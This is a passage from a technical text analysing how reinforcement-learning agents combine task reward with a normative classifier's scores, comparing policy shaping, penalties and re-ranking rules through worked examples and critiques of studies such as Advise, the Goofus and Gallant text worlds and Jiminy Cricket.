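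The comparison favours Advise in one respect. The researchers tuned the other methods with perfect labels and kept those settings when the labels got worse, whereas Advise received the correct value of $C$ each time. They acknowledge that other settings might have helped the other methods. However, they tested Advise with wrong values of $C$ too. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the labels almost useless, and an estimate of 1 sped up learning in both games. But they warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse final policy, especially when labels are rare.

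The other methods also had to be retuned for a larger task. On a 6 × 6 Frogger grid with four cars, Advise still learned faster than the agent without labels, but the other three methods had almost no effect. This was because their trainer's influence faded at a rate that suited the small grid, and the larger grid took far longer to learn.

### Is a count of labels a value?

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper, one reviewer objected that counting labels essentially converts them into values, which Advise was supposed to avoid. Griffith and colleagues replied that $\Delta$ only affects how likely the agent is to choose an action and never mixes with the Q-values.

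When only one action can be right, Advise multiplies the agent's probability for an action by $(C/(1-C))^{\Delta}$. On a logarithmic scale, this adds $\Delta \ln(C/(1-C))$ to the action's score, so at $C = 0.8$ each surplus label adds 1.39. This is a weighted sum like the one in action biasing, but the weight comes from the labels' error rate, which a researcher can measure, rather than from a guess about how many points a label is worth.

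As $C$ approaches 0.5, the factor approaches 1 and leaves the agent's own policy unchanged. The same reviewer was therefore wrong to complain that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even if one is less reliable.

The defence doesn't apply to norms. The trainer and the Q-values both estimate which action is best for the task, so if their estimates differ, at least one is wrong, and their reliability determines how much each should count. A normative classifier and a Q-value can conflict even when both are right. For example, shoving through the queue may be the fastest way to deliver the parcel and also be unacceptable. The designer can use the classifier's error rate to judge how likely it is that the shove breaks a norm, but not to decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid it.

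Advise also assumes that errors in the labels are independent. Repeated labels from a person add evidence, because someone who mislabels an action once may label it correctly the next time. But a classifier that misclassifies a sentence will make the same error every time, so repeating the label adds no evidence.

### What people accept

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested the method in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) with 26 university volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers set $C$ to 0.7 and combined the resulting probabilities with those of an ordinary Q-learning agent. Q-learning eventually mastered both boards without help, so they measured the average score over 1,000 games of learning.

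They also had a simulated teacher label the same actions. The teacher had found one policy that always won, and it marked any departure from it as bad.

| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

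People did better than the simulated teacher, which surprised Cederborg and colleagues. This was probably because people accepted several ways of winning, while the simulated teacher rejected good moves that differed from its own. Unlike Griffith and colleagues, Cederborg and colleagues did not assume a single right action, so the formula allowed several actions to be right at once. Similarly, a norm rules out some actions and lets the agent choose among the rest.

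The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time, so the researchers had to decide what silence meant. The agent learned faster when it counted silence as approval, even when the volunteers had been told that silence meant disapproval. This may not reveal much about people, because the moves in the videos were better than random ones, and an agent that received a "right" label for every one of those moves did better than one that received a "wrong" label for every one. The choice of default still matters, and a designer also has to make it when a normative classifier scores an action with no moral significance, such as opening a door.

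Counting labels works only if the agent returns to states where it has already received labels. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, replaced the counts with a neural network that learns from labels to estimate how likely an action is to be right in any state. The agent multiplies these estimates by its own policy, as in Advise. Like a normative classifier, the network can evaluate situations that nobody has labelled.

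They tested the method on a simulated robot arm and averaged the results over 100 random settings, since a designer with human trainers would rarely be able to tune them. When all the labels were correct, the total over the learning period was 16% higher than without labels. When 75% or 60% were correct, the difference was not statistically significant. The network's influence faded during training, which would not suit a norm.

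### Four rules for re-ranking

Systems that re-rank actions with a normative score have used several formulas. In each, $\pi(a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to action $a$ based on the task alone.

- Multiplying probabilities, as in Advise: $\pi'(a) \propto \pi(a)\,p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the classifier's probability that the action is acceptable.
- Subtracting a penalty: $Q'(a) = Q(a) - \lambda$ if the classifier flags the action, and $Q'(a) = Q(a)$ otherwise. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), a study of agents in text adventure games, uses this rule with $\lambda = 10$, which it describes as large enough to effectively ban flagged actions.
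- Averaging two distributions: $\pi'(a) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{norm}}(a)$, where $\pi_{\text{norm}}$ is a softmax over the normative scores of the available actions. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, apply this rule to agents that have finished training.
- Multiplying logits by a score: $L'_a = L_a \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}})$. Al Nahian and colleagues use this rule in their policy-shaping agent.

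Suppose the clerk is carrying a parcel and has four possible actions. The task scores serve as both Q-values and logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. The normative score is the difference between the classifier's two logits, so a score of −2 means a 12% probability that the action is acceptable, and a score of 1 means 73%. The penalty is 10 for any action with a negative normative score, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

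| Action | Task score | Normative score | Task alone | Multiply | Penalty | Average | Logit × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shove through the queue | 2 | −2 | 64.4% | 24.2% | under 0.1% | 33.4% | 0.2% |
| Go round the queue | 1 | 1 | 23.7% | 54.5% | 73.1% | 35.7% | 24.4% |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 8.7% | 20.1% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 9.0% |
| Pick a fight | −1 | −2 | 3.2% | 1.2% | under 0.1% | 2.8% | 66.4% |

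With the last rule, the clerk will probably pick a fight, although this is the worst option for the task. Picking a fight has a logit of −1 and a normative score of −2, so the product of the two is +2. The rule works as intended for the shove, whose logit is positive.

Logits have no natural zero, so a network could have learned 7, 6, 5 and 4 instead of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and have exactly the same policy. With those logits, the products are −14, 6, 5 and −8, and the clerk almost never shoves or fights. The reason is that

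$$(L_a + c)\,n_a = L_a n_a + c\,n_a$$

so a constant $c$ that makes no difference to the original policy becomes a weight on the normative score $n_a$. This weight can also be negative. If the network gave out the logarithms of its probabilities, which are valid logits and never positive, the clerk would pick a fight 99.7% of the time.

Even when every logit is positive, the clerk chooses at random if the classifier gives every action a neutral score of 0, because all the products are then 0 and what the clerk has learned about the task has no effect. If every action has a score of −1, the clerk's preferences are reversed.

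Adding a constant to every task score doesn't affect the other three rules, but changing the scale affects all three. The next table gives the combined probability that the clerk shoves or fights, with the original task scores and after each of two changes.

| Rule | Original scores | 5 added to each | Each multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 67.6% | 67.6% | over 99.9% |
| Multiply | 25.4% | 25.4% | over 99.9% |
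| Penalty | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Average | 36.2% | 36.2% | 52.4% |
| Logit × score | 66.6% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The task scores might grow tenfold simply because the post office now awards 10 points for a parcel instead of 1. The clerk's preferences then become much stronger, and a factor of 0.12 is too weak to stop the shove. A penalty of 10 only cancels the shove's advantage, so the clerk shoves half the time. The penalty acts as a ban only if it is large compared with the differences between Q-values. A penalty of 10 would have had little effect in Pac-Man, where winning is worth 500 points.

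Multiplying probabilities rules out an action only if the classifier gives it a probability of exactly 0. Otherwise a confident agent can override the classifier. Suppose the clerk gives the shove 99% and going round 1%, and the classifier gives them 12% and 100%. The products are 0.119 and 0.01, so the clerk shoves 92% of the time. The product is roughly the chance that an action is both the best for the task and acceptable. A designer usually wants the best of the acceptable actions, which may have had little chance of being the best overall.

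Averaging has the opposite weakness. An action keeps at least $1-\alpha$ of its original probability, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the clerk shoves at least 32% of the time, whatever the classifier's output. Banning an action requires setting $\alpha$ to 1, and then the task has no effect on what the clerk does. But the classifier's share of the average is fixed at $\alpha$, so a tenfold increase in the task scores does less damage than it does with multiplication. Mujtaba and colleagues also average over several classifiers, one for each kind of behaviour, such as killing or stealing. With ten classifiers, a very low score from one affects only a tenth of the classifiers' share.

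When every available action is flagged, the penalty lowers all the scores by the same amount, so the agent still chooses the best action for the task. If the policy were instead multiplied by probabilities of exactly 0, the agent would have no action to choose. However, the penalty is the same for a rude remark as for a stabbing, because the threshold discards the size of the classifier's score.

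Multiplying logits doesn't require the two scores to have common units, because scaling every task score by the same positive number leaves the order of the products unchanged. However, both scores need a meaningful zero, and the actor's logits don't have one.

An agent that uses a re-ranking rule during training may also learn to counteract it. In actor-critic learning, if the updates apply to the re-ranked probabilities, they make a shove that increases the return more probable after re-ranking. If the rule multiplies logits, the network can do this by giving the shove a negative logit. If it multiplies probabilities, the network can raise the shove's logit enough to cancel the classifier's factor. Q-learning avoids this problem because its Q-values estimate the task return and aren't adjusted to make particular actions more likely.

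### Where adding and re-ranking agree

Consider a task that lasts for a single step. The agent has learned the reward $r(a)$ for each action and chooses with a softmax at temperature $T$:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)/T}}$$

At a low temperature the agent nearly always takes the best action, and at a high one it chooses more evenly. If it learns from the weighted sum $r(a) + w\,n(a)$ instead, its policy is

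$$\pi_{\text{sum}}(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)/T}\,e^{w\,n(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)/T}\,e^{w\,n(b)/T}} = \frac{\pi(a)\,e^{w\,n(a)/T}}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,e^{w\,n(b)/T}}$$

The first step writes the exponential of a sum as a product, and the second divides the top and bottom by $\sum_b e^{r(b)/T}$. The last expression is the policy learned from the task reward alone, re-ranked by multiplying each probability by $e^{w\,n(a)/T}$. In a one-step problem, adding the normative reward therefore gives exactly the same policy as re-ranking the actions.

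In the four-action example, with $w = T = 1$, the weighted sums are 0, 2, 1 and −3, which give probabilities of 9.0%, 66.2%, 24.4% and 0.4%. Multiplying the original probabilities by $e^{-2}$ or $e^{1}$ and renormalising gives the same probabilities.

Two of the four rules fit this pattern. Subtracting a penalty is the same as adding a normative reward of −1, weighted by $\lambda$, for flagged actions. Multiplying by $p(a)$ is the same as adding $T \ln p(a)$, so at a temperature of 1, a factor of 0.12 amounts to a penalty of 2.13. Averaging and multiplying logits don't fit, because the normative reward that would reproduce them also depends on the task scores.

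The fourth premise of the case for policy shaping was that re-ranking needs no exchange rate. This is false for these two rules, because the rate is $w$ in both methods. If the factor $p(a)$ stays fixed, the rate also depends on the temperature $T$. A designer who then lowers $T$ to make the clerk more decisive also reduces the penalty of $T \ln p(a)$.

The equivalence concerns the policy after learning. During learning, re-ranking keeps the advantage that it works from the first step.

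### Where they part

Over several steps, the two methods use different estimates of the future. An agent that learns from the sum includes later normative rewards in its Q-values. An agent that re-ranks adds only the normative score of the next action to a Q-value based on the task:

$$Q_{\text{sum}}(s,a) = R_{\text{env}} + w\,R_{\text{norm}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{sum}}(s')\big]$$

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = R_{\text{env}} + w\,R_{\text{norm}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{env}}(s')\big]$$

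Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, calculated from both rewards in the first line and from the task reward alone in the second. If $\gamma$ is 0, the last terms disappear and the methods give the same result.

Suppose one corridor leads to a reward of 2 but requires a shove at the end, and a second leads to a reward of 1 without one. With a penalty of 2 for the shove and no discounting, the corridors are worth 0 and 1 under the weighted sum, so an agent trained on it takes the second. Entering either corridor is unobjectionable in itself, so an agent that uses policy shaping to re-rank its actions compares only their task rewards, 2 and 1, and takes the first.

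Giving the normative reward a Q-function of its own would bring in the future, but adding the two Q-functions would still not reproduce the sum. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) proves this for agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices varied, which makes a softmax policy the best one. For a combined reward $b\,r_1 + (1-b)\,r_2$, with $b$ between 0 and 1, the correct Q-function is

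$$Q_b(s,a) = b\,Q_1(s,a) + (1-b)\,Q_2(s,a) - D_b(s,a)$$

Each Q-function on the right is calculated as if the agent will pursue only one objective from the next step on. The agent can't follow both plans, so the average is too optimistic, and $D_b$ corrects for this. The correction is 0 if future rewards don't count or if both objectives lead to the same behaviour from then on, and it grows as the two plans differ more at later steps. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise finds that the sum of the separate Q-functions is exact for one step and that its error grows with the number of steps. The error is therefore likely to matter most in long tasks where the norms often conflict with the task.

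### One token at a time

Language models provide a current example of the same problem. In reward-guided decoding, the designer leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a reward model to re-rank the candidates for each next token. In the form given by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, the new probability of a token $y_t$ is proportional to

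$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\;e^{\,w\,r(x,\,y_{1:t})}$$

This formula applies the multiplication rule again. Here $x$ is the prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $r$ is the reward model's score for the text up to and including the new token.

The rule is exact for a complete response. Developers often train a model to maximise a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far it has moved from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for this objective gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the whole response is a single action, this is a one-step problem, so training and re-ranking give the same result. For a single token, the correct factor depends on every possible continuation of the response, so it can't be calculated in practice.

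Chittepu and colleagues use a separate cost model for harmful content and re-rank by $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost. The designer sets a limit on the average cost, and a search over sample responses finds the $\lambda$ that meets it. The search is simple because the average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases. They describe $\lambda$ as a "shadow price for harmfulness", meaning an exchange rate between reward and cost. The limit applies exactly only when complete responses are re-ranked. With token-by-token re-ranking, the same $\lambda$ is a reasonable guess but isn't guaranteed to meet the limit.

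Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of scoring a token without accounting for the rest of the response in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. The correct factor for a token uses its Q-value, the reward expected for the finished response. They compared their own value model, trained to predict the final reward, with a method that applies an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text. They used a different reward model to score the finished responses to 100 general and 100 harmful requests.

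| Score used for re-ranking | Qwen3-1.7B, general | Qwen3-1.7B, harmful | Llama-3.2-1B, general | Llama-3.2-1B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 | −6.47 | −17.96 | −21.17 |
| Reward model on unfinished text | −9.57 | −3.51 | −18.05 | −17.34 |
| Value model | 5.53 | 16.25 | −8.52 | −3.78 |

Judging the unfinished text helped a little with harmful requests but made Qwen's answers to general requests much worse than they were without re-ranking. The value model improved the results in all four columns, but it needs training on complete responses, so the designer no longer avoids learning from the second reward. That learning happens in the re-ranking model, and the language model stays unchanged.

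## The normative classifier tested in three text worlds

The claim that policy shaping balances the two rewards better than a sum comes from experiments by Al Nahian and colleagues in three small text games. They write in their introduction that policy shaping did better than "other techniques such as summing reward signals", but the formulas they give for their agents contain no sum.

### A locker room, a bank robbery and a post office

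The games were built in TextWorld, a framework for games in which the player reads a description of a room and types commands. The agents recognised each state by the name of the room and the people and objects in it, and chose from a list of the commands possible at that moment, so they didn't have to learn to read or write. Text suited the experiment because the normative classifier takes sentences as input, and because people's opinion of an action often depends on how it is described.

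In Playground World, the agent belongs to a sports team getting ready for a game. It has to collect its gear, put it on, join the team meeting and go out to the playground. Joining the meeting earns a large reward, and the other steps earn small ones. The agent can also help its teammates and pay attention in the meeting, or it can interrupt, annoy and make fun of people. None of this earns environmental reward. Of the three worlds, this is the closest to the comic strip the researchers trained the classifier on.

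In Superhero World, the agent has to find out about a bank robbery and then stop it. Each part earns a small reward, and finishing the game earns another of the same size. The agent can beat an informant and shoot the robbers, or question the informant politely and persuade the robbers to surrender. The violent route is shorter, so an agent that discounts later rewards will prefer it. The agent loses if it goes to the wrong bank or lets the robbers escape.

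Clerk World is set in a post office. Ten forms are scattered around the building, each stamped form earns a small reward, and completing the job earns a larger one. The clerk can also use the commands "aid" and "ask" on a coworker and the customers. Each time it does, it forfeits the reward for one form chosen at random, although it may still stamp that form. Al Nahian and colleagues use this rule to represent the time that helping takes. The clerk therefore has to give up part of its reward to behave well, while the hero only has to take a longer route.

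### Descriptions by fifty strangers

The researchers recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to describe the actions. Had the researchers written the descriptions themselves, they could easily have chosen words that suited the classifier. Each person read a description of a place, a role and a command, and wrote a phrase about someone in that role carrying out the command. For a shopper who eats a carrot in a grocery aisle, the paper gives the example "He ate the carrot but it was gross." The researchers discarded incomplete answers and kept three random phrases for each action in each world. At every step, the program picked one of the three at random for the classifier to score.

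As the carrot example shows, this procedure removes the researchers' bias but adds details that aren't in the command. A classifier that has learned to associate disgust with bad behaviour might give the shopper a lower score for a remark about taste.

### Two products and a re-ranking

All the agents use actor-critic learning. The baseline learns from the environmental reward alone. The other three, whose names begin with GG for *Goofus and Gallant*, also use the classifier's two logits.

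- GG-pos multiplies the environmental reward by one logit: $R = R_{\text{env}} \times L_{\text{norm}}$.
- GG-mix multiplies it by the difference between the logits: $R = R_{\text{env}} \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}})$.
- GG-shaped leaves the environmental reward as it is and re-ranks the available actions, multiplying the actor's logit for each one by the same difference.

Al Nahian and colleagues trained each agent five times in each world and averaged the results. Training took 4,000 episodes in Playground World, 2,500 in Superhero World and 1,000 in Clerk World. An episode lasted at most 50 steps in Clerk World and 100 in the other worlds.

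They measured behaviour by the share of normative actions, $n_{\text{norm}}/(n_{\text{norm}}+n_{\text{task}})$. Task actions are those needed for the shortest route through the game, and all other actions count as normative unless they lose the game. Taken literally, this definition is far too broad, since it would count annoying a teammate as normative because doing so isn't part of the shortest route and doesn't lose the game. For the clerk, dropping a form or looking around the room would count as much as helping a customer. In Superhero World, where the shortest route is the violent one, they compared normative actions with non-normative ones.

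### Where the products work

All four agents learned to earn the maximum environmental reward in Playground World and Superhero World. Good behaviour in these worlds requires at most some extra steps, so an agent can behave well and still earn the full reward.

In Superhero World, the baseline found the violent shortcut. GG-pos and GG-mix took normative actions almost exclusively. GG-shaped, which used policy shaping, took more normative actions than non-normative ones, but not consistently, so it acted less normatively than both agents that changed the reward.

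Multiplication suits this world because the violent act also earns the reward. Beating the informant produces the information, which completes the first part of the task. If this part is worth 1 and the classifier scores the beating at −0.5, GG-mix turns the reward into a penalty of 0.5, while a polite question scored at 0.5 still earns 0.5. Classifier mistakes do little harm for actions that earn no environmental reward. Walking to the bank, for example, has a product of 0 whatever its score. GG-shaped lacks this protection because a bad score for any available action immediately changes that action's logit.

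The formulas have flaws that these games barely test. GG-pos uses only one of the classifier's two logits, although the classification depends on the difference between them. If $L_{\text{norm}}$ is 1 for asking and 0.5 for beating, the reward for asking is twice as large. Adding 5 to all the logits would leave the classifications unchanged, but the reward for asking would then be only 9% larger. GG-mix avoids this problem but has another with negative rewards. An unacceptable action with a task reward of −1 and a score of −0.5 gets a combined reward of +0.5, since the two minus signs cancel.

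### Zero times kindness

In Clerk World, the baseline earned the most environmental reward and learned not to help anyone. GG-pos and GG-mix also learned to take almost no altruistic actions. GG-shaped was two to six times more normative throughout training but earned only about 40% of the highest environmental reward.

GG-pos and GG-mix multiply the environmental reward by a score, so a kind act that earns no task reward earns nothing. Helping a customer has an environmental reward of 0, and in this world it also loses the agent a form. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that GG-pos and GG-mix didn't help because the normative reward "added" to the environmental one was too small to make up for the lost forms. That would be a good explanation for a weighted sum with too low a weight, but it doesn't fit formulas that multiply.

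Suppose each form is worth 1, stamping has a normative score of 0.5 and helping has a score of 3. The table leaves out discounting and the reward for finishing.

| Behaviour | GG-mix | Weighted sum with $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stamp ten forms | $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ | $10 + 5 = 15$ |
| Help one customer and stamp ten forms, one of them unpaid | $9 \times 0.5 = 4.5$ | $9 + 5 + 3 = 17$ |

The GG-mix clerk loses 0.5 by helping, and it would lose the same amount if helping had a score of 300. Doubling all of the classifier's scores doubles both of the clerk's totals, so stamping still has the higher total. With the weighted sum, helping has the higher total when $w$ is above one third. An experiment could easily distinguish the two explanations by scaling up the classifier's output, because the clerk would eventually start helping if the reward is a sum but never if it is a product.

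The result may even be negative. At one point the paper describes Clerk World as penalising the environmental reward for every altruistic action. If the game delivers this penalty as an immediate reward of −1, a kind act with a score of 3 earns −3, so a higher classifier score for helping increases the agent's loss.

The Playground results fit the formulas less well. GG-pos and GG-shaped both took normative actions about 40% of the time, while the baseline learned that they were unnecessary. Helping a teammate earns no environmental reward, so GG-pos should have no more reason to do it than the baseline. Part of the difference may come from the broad definition of a normative action, which also includes loitering in the locker room.

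Another possibility is that the program added the scores, as the explanation for Clerk World suggests, and the printed formulas are wrong. An added score that is nearly always positive would reward harmless extra actions in Playground World and the longer, peaceful route in Superhero World. It would give the clerk almost no reason to help, because the classifier gave stamping and helping similar scores. In that case the study tested a sum, but apparently with only one weight, so it provides little evidence about whether a better weight exists.

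### Walking south and beating an informant

Al Nahian and colleagues publish the classifier's average scores for 36 actions. They normalised the scores for the two labels, but the pairs don't add up to 1, so it is safest to compare the two scores for each action. The last column below shows the difference.

| Action | Normative | Non-normative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
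| Avoid meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 | 0.148 |
| Wait | 0.368 | 0.235 | 0.133 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | 0.127 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 | 0.122 |
| Aid | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0.110 |
| Stamp | 0.361 | 0.271 | 0.090 |
| Join meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | 0.035 |
| Prompt surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | 0.015 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
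| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

Only five of the 36 actions have a negative difference: beating the informant and walking north, south, east or west. Shooting the robbers counts as more normative than not, and it scores slightly higher than persuading them to surrender. Making fun of others scores higher than joining the meeting. Walking south has the lowest score, well below beating the informant.

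The comic strip is about children's manners, so an unfamiliar setting could explain the classifier's result with the robbers. It can't explain the result in the locker room, because annoying and teasing people is exactly what Goofus does, and the researchers had designed Playground World to resemble the strip.

The wording of the action descriptions is part of the trouble. Al Nahian and colleagues expected their writers to use charged language for actions such as shooting, but found it more often in descriptions of ambiguous actions such as "go", "wait" and "look". The phrase with the highest non-normative score in the table, 0.471, is about walking north. Someone who has to write a full sentence about a person going north will probably invent a reason for the walk, and the classifier then scores that reason.

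The classifier's errors on walking matter most for GG-shaped. A clerk has to walk to find the forms. GG-shaped makes an action less likely when it has a positive logit and a negative normative score, so the clerk may stay in a room with no forms left. Negative scores for walking need not affect GG-pos or GG-mix, because walking earns no reward to multiply.

### Three ways of describing the same robbery

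The wording of the phrases had a large effect in a further experiment. Al Nahian and colleagues divided the phrases into three sets, each describing every action once, and trained GG-mix on one set at a time. In Superhero World, the streets, robbers and rewards were the same each time. The agent learned to strongly prefer the normative actions with two of the sets, but learned a mixture of normative and non-normative actions with the third, because the classifier labelled some of its phrases the opposite way from the researchers.

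In the main experiments the phrases changed at random from step to step, which affects the two kinds of agent differently. Suppose an action has phrases with scores of 2, 2 and −1. An agent that receives the score through its reward meets all three phrases many times and learns the average of 1, so the one negative score doesn't stop it from taking the action. GG-shaped applies the score of whichever phrase it draws, so it is likely to choose the action when the score is 2 and avoid it when the score is −1. Al Nahian and colleagues give this as the reason for GG-shaped's inconsistent behaviour in Superhero World.

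This is an advantage of putting a noisy score into the reward, but a designer can give policy shaping the same advantage by averaging the scores of several descriptions before re-ranking. Averaging helps only if most descriptions get the right score, and the average for "make fun of others" is wrong.

### Kind or merely erratic?

GG-shaped's record in Clerk World could come from trading task reward for kindness or from choosing actions more randomly. A more random agent would also stamp fewer forms and take more of the actions that the task doesn't need, some of which are helpful.

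The formula for GG-shaped can cause this. Suppose the clerk's logits are 4 for stamping, 1 for aiding a customer and 0 for waiting. Without the classifier, it helps 4.7% of the time. If the published scores come from a softmax, the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' scores is approximately the difference between their logits, which is 0.29 for stamping, 0.36 for aiding and 0.45 for waiting. Multiplying the clerk's logits by these differences gives 1.15, 0.36 and 0, and the clerk then helps 26% of the time.

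Helping has become more than five times as likely, mostly because all the factors are below 1. Such factors shrink the differences between the clerk's logits and make its choices more even, whether or not the scores reflect norms. If the classifier had scored all three actions 0.36, the clerk would still help about 21% of the time.

Scaling the classifier's output changes how reliably GG-shaped chooses its top-ranked action, but not how it weighs norms against the task. Al Nahian and colleagues write that a designer can use this scaling to adjust how much GG-shaped favours normative actions. In this example, however, tripling the output reduces helping from 26% to 8%. Every product triples, so the actions stay in the same order and the clerk chooses the top one, stamping, more often.

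The trained network might have learned larger logits to compensate, so the example doesn't prove that GG-shaped behaved this way. Kind acts could also explain the lost reward. If all ten forms are worth the same and each kind act cancels a different one, six kind acts remove 60% of the reward for forms. But Al Nahian and colleagues observe that the environmental reward in Clerk World fell later in training without a matching increase in normative actions, which suggests that something besides kindness was reducing it.

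A separate count of "aid" and "ask", without the other actions that the definition includes, would help to settle the matter. So would a control agent that uses the same formula with the classifier's scores shuffled among the actions. If the control helped customers just as often, the classifier's judgement of norms would have contributed nothing.

### What a sum would have done

Al Nahian and colleagues also tried including the classifier in the training loss, the quantity that the network's updates reduce. They adapted this method from earlier work on discouraging a language model from writing non-normative text. Agents trained this way "generally struggled to converge", and the paper gives no figures for them. This may be the closest the study came to adding the two signals, but it doesn't show how a sum would have balanced them if training had worked.

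Later accounts of the work don't repeat the claim about sums. *PhD Proposal by Spencer Frazier* (2022), a Georgia Tech announcement, says only that the classifier guided agents to "less non-normative behavior". Frazier was one of the study's two lead researchers. The 2025 follow-up on the comic strip, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, lists no new comparison of ways to combine rewards among its contributions.

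The published scores let us predict how a weighted sum would have done in Clerk World. If the normative reward is the difference in the table, weighted by $w$, and the clerk can wait, then aiding a customer earns $0.110w$ but forfeits the reward for a form. Waiting earns $0.133w$ and forfeits nothing, so a clerk that has learned to maximise the sum will prefer waiting to helping at any positive weight. It will stamp its forms if the weight is low and stand still for all 50 steps if the weight is very high.

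A summed baseline would therefore probably have failed too. That failure would have looked like evidence against adding rewards, but the cause would have been the classifier, which rates doing nothing above helping. A fair test needs a classifier that rates helping clearly above waiting and stamping, with the same scores given to a policy-shaping agent and to a summed agent at several weights.

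## Penalties and re-ranking compared in larger text games

Later in 2021, in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues compared penalties with re-ranking, which had not been done in the three small text worlds. They gave two agents the same moral classifier. One agent lost 0.5 points of reward for each action the classifier flagged, which is a weighted sum with a normative reward of −1 and a weight of 0.5. The other learned from the task reward and subtracted 10 from the Q-value of each flagged action when choosing what to do.

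### Twenty-five games from the 1980s

The agents played 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s, such as *Zork I* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The player reads a description of a scene and types a command. A person needs hours to finish a game. Together, the games contain 1,838 locations, compared with 12 in the worlds of Al Nahian and colleagues.

Over six months, a group of students read the games' source code, more than 400,000 lines, and labelled every morally significant event. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is rated 3, theft 2 and trespassing 1. An episode's immorality score is the sum of the ratings for everything bad that the agent does to others. The games often reward such acts. When experts play for the highest score, 17.2% of the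 actions that earn them points are immoral.

The baseline agent, CALM, uses a small language model to propose commands and a second network to estimate their Q-values. It then picks a command with a softmax over those values. Training lasted 15,000 steps, with up to 100 actions per episode. Agents usually get stuck early in these games, so the researchers also started them 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way along an expert's route.

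The classifier was a language model fine-tuned on short descriptions of everyday behaviour. It read each command as a sentence, such as "I open mailbox.", and scored how immoral the action was. Commands that scored above 0.39 were flagged. The researchers chose this threshold so that the classifier would flag 10% of the harmless commands in a sample from the games. Apart from setting the threshold, they used the moral labels only for evaluation.

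### One classifier, two kinds of penalty

The researchers also tested both penalties using the students' own annotations as perfect labels in place of the classifier. Completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent earned.

| Agent | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Random Q-values | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Baseline | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty of 0.5 | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping with a penalty of 10 | 1.90 | 3.64% |
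| Reward penalty, perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Both penalties reduced immorality with almost no loss of points. Policy shaping reduced it more on average and in 18 of the 25 games. Hendrycks and colleagues write that policy shaping cut immorality per episode by 64% compared with the baseline, but it fell from 3.13 to 1.90, which is a cut of 39%. Just over half of the total reduction comes from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. In the other 23, average immorality fell by about a quarter.

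The agents earned most of their points near the start of an episode but kept committing violations at a steady rate, so ending episodes early would also have lowered the baseline's immorality while keeping most of its points. Policy shaping did better than this shortened baseline at every episode length, and it produced fewer immoral actions at every stage of training.

Label quality mattered much more than where the penalty was applied. With the classifier, policy shaping scored 0.25 lower on immorality than the reward penalty. Replacing the classifier with perfect labels lowered the policy-shaping agent's immorality by a further 1.77. These labels are perfect only in that they match the scoring. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, asked crowd workers to judge 210 of the labelled situations in context. The workers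 agreed with the label on whether the event was good or bad in 67% of cases, but they also agreed on who was affected and how good or bad it was in only 24%.

An agent that earns less than 4% of the points rarely has to choose between following a norm and making progress. Experts who play from beginning to end accumulate an average immorality score of 22.8, although their routes include few unnecessary violations. An agent that never harmed anyone therefore probably could not finish many of the games. The table shows that agents can avoid unnecessary violations and lose few points, but it provides little evidence about violations that the task rewards.

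### A fine of 0.5 against a penalty of 10

The comparison is unfair to the reward penalty because the penalty subtracted from Q-values is 20 times larger. When an agent makes only one choice, subtracting 10 from a Q-value has the same effect as learning from a reward penalty of 10.

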